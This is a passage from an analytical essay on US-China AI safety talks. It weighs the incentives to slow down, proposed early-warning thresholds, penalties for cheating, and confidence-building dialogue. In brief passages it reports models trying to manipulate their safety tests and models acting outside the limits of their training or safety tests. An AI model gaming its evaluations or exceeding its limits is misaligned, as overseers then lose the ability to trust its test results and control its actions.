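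Some domestic warnings are also aimed at foreigners. The party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence. He says it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush into disaster. But the interviewer complains that some developed countries are moving as fast as they can, and Zeng says those with advanced technology have a special duty not to develop superintelligence blindly. China Daily then published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

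Preparations are more convincing than articles. Karson and Koh report that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) cites a newspaper profile of Bessent that described a standing effort inside the US administration to monitor risks including runaway systems. Officials have little reason to do such work purely for show, since most of it happens out of sight. But both countries could be preparing for accidents because they intend to keep developing AI.

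### Who gains from slowing down

Each country would like the other to slow down, whatever its own plans. The side that is behind may also gain if both slow down. In May 2026, Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The effect depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose China is eight months behind. If both countries stop for six months, China is still eight months behind when they start again. If they instead agree not to go beyond what the best American models can do today, American companies have to stop at once, while Chinese companies can continue for eight months and close the gap.

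A country that is behind therefore has a selfish reason to warn about the most advanced models, even if it isn't afraid of them. This is the main problem with *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It quotes Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and a Chinese ambassador's statement in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button. MIRI reads the statements as signs that China wants to coordinate, but a government that mainly wanted American companies to stop could have made all of them.

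In MIRI's defence, China has sent such messages for years and to many audiences, and several of its leading scientists have warned in their own names that AI could kill everyone. MIRI also claims only that China is willing to talk about governance, which is easier to establish than willingness to hold back. The United States could test whether China would hold back by making a specific offer. China's acceptance of a stop that left it eight months behind would be much better evidence than another speech.

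Kimmel doubts that it would. He points out that China seems to be trying to catch up in nuclear weapons before it negotiates limits on them, and thinks it may treat AI the same way.

Chinese officials have a matching reason to discount American warnings. Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay in which he also argued that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called this a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). If both countries slowed down but only China had trouble buying chips, the American lead could become permanent.

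The best reply is that the United States doesn't need safety talks to contain China. It restricted chip sales long before the dialogue began and has tightened the rules since. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks, and they warn against using them to pressure China into giving up open-source models. China can't rely on such assurances, because a government that wanted to use the talks for containment would give them too. But China can see whether American negotiators ask for anything that would hold back only Chinese companies.

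Keeping China's open models and US chip controls off the agenda probably makes it easier to start talking, but it also rules out the concessions that would reveal most about each side. China would give up something valuable by restricting its models, as would the United States by relaxing its controls.

### Choosing a place to stop

Neither country can promise to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, because neither knows when that will be. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, pledges failed when players were this unsure of the danger threshold.

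To get around this, Wagman (2026) proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their safety tests, or an unusual rise in computing power. If those signs showed that safeguards couldn't keep up with the danger, both would slow or pause specified work. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that neither country would try it, since she doesn't expect them to trust each other.

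An agreed warning sign gives both sides a known line, but crossing it doesn't cause a catastrophe as missing the target did in Barrett's game. Each country therefore has to be deterred by what the other would do if it crossed. If secretly continuing is worth 10, the penalty has to be more than 25 when the other side has a 40 per cent chance of finding out, and more than 100 when the chance is 10 per cent. Some of Wagman's signs, such as how much research AI is doing, are visible mainly inside the companies, where the other side is least likely to detect a crossing.

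The warning signs would also tend to stop the leader first, for the same reason a limit on capabilities would. The United States might demand something in return, which would make the agreement harder to reach. Wagman's central point still holds, because penalties can keep an agreement going when promises can't. But the two governments would have to negotiate the penalties and how to check compliance, and neither has publicly offered to start.

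### What governments can promise for companies

Even if Xi believed what Trump said about guardrails, he would still have to guess what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were going to do. Bessent said in May that everything the leading American companies had done with the government on AI safety was voluntary. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) calls the administration's review of new models before release only nominally voluntary, so the government may have more influence than Bessent's statement suggests. But reviewing a finished model doesn't commit its developer to build the next one more slowly.

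China can give its companies orders more easily, but a promise from Xi would also leave Americans guessing whether he meant to give them.

Company leaders often say they have to race because of China. If they mean it, believable Chinese restraint would make it easier for them to slow down. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, suspects that they feel more pressure from each other. In that case, a Chinese promise would remove an excuse for racing but leave most of the pressure, because an American company that slowed down would still fear losing customers to its American rivals.

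The September pauses don't settle the matter. Amodei and Altman slowed down without any Chinese promise, so fear of China did not force them to race at full speed. Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, but the competitive pressure Altman mentioned came from the United States.

### What modest talks could achieve

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, would judge the dialogue by a lower standard. She points out that it has no enforcement or verification and won't restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them. She sees it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so lowers the risk that an accident leads to a conflict.

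This reading of the talks fits the theory best. Neither side wants to fight a war over a software fault, so both have some reason to be truthful about accidents, and neither has to believe the other will give up the race. The best argument against this reading is the record of unanswered calls. Governments have tended to cut contact when relations were worst, which is when a confidence-building measure would be most useful. Routine meetings might help, since officials who already know each other may find it easier to call.

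MacCarthy and Schonander also have modest aims. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share ways of testing models and making them safer, without negotiating. Each country would then decide whether to act on what it learned. They blame some of the trouble at the 2024 Geneva meeting on a mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials.

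The two countries' interests are fairly close here. If an accident in China could hurt Americans, the United States wants Chinese laboratories to know how to prevent it and has no reason to mislead them about what works. It may still leave things out, because a detailed test can reveal what a country's own models can do, and better methods of control could make its rival's military AI more useful. As with Crawford and Sobel's manager, partly shared interests would probably lead to honest but vague statements.

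Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants the talks to go beyond sharing information and aim for some limits on Chinese AI and modest limits on American AI. He could fairly object that if each side does only what it would have chosen anyway, a race that is already too fast won't slow down. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that limits might come later, once regular contact has built some trust. That is possible, but contact alone won't build trust if every type of government would attend the same meetings.

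Sceptics doubt that even modest talks will achieve much. Kimmel, who supports the dialogue, says either side might want to talk and do nothing, whether to add an achievement to a difficult summit, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as vital to their competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), thinks an alert system is within reach but expects it to do little to reduce competition.

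They are probably right about the race, but the talks can still be useful. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of one long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and security to mutual interest rather than trust. Sun makes a similar point about the alert system in Lim and Kok's article. The system requires the two countries only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

### Has either government changed course?

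Some contacts have continued since the September summit. A US-Chinese military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). This was the group's fourth meeting, so it might have happened without the summit.

The two governments have shown little sign of restraint in the race itself. In September, Xiao advised both not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders hugged briefly but did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls. Neither government has announced a limit on how powerful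 an AI system its companies may build.

Even so, either government might hold back if it were sure enough that its rival would too. In the worked example of an AI race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if one side races, a state should hold back only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will. A government that was 41 per cent sure would keep racing even if it badly wanted both to stop, and outsiders could not tell it from one that wanted to win at any cost. Also, only about ten weeks have passed since the September summit, and outsiders would struggle to notice if a government quietly decided not to fund a dangerous project.

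A slowdown would be hard to interpret too. Chinese companies might train fewer large models because they can't get chips, and American companies might pause because of an accident, as OpenAI did. The 2015 hacking pledge looked like a success until FireEye's figures showed that Chinese intrusions had started falling a year earlier.

An early incident report would be easier to judge, because the government receiving it would know whether it had already noticed the problem and could check the details. There may be many incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund lists cases from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their training or safety tests.
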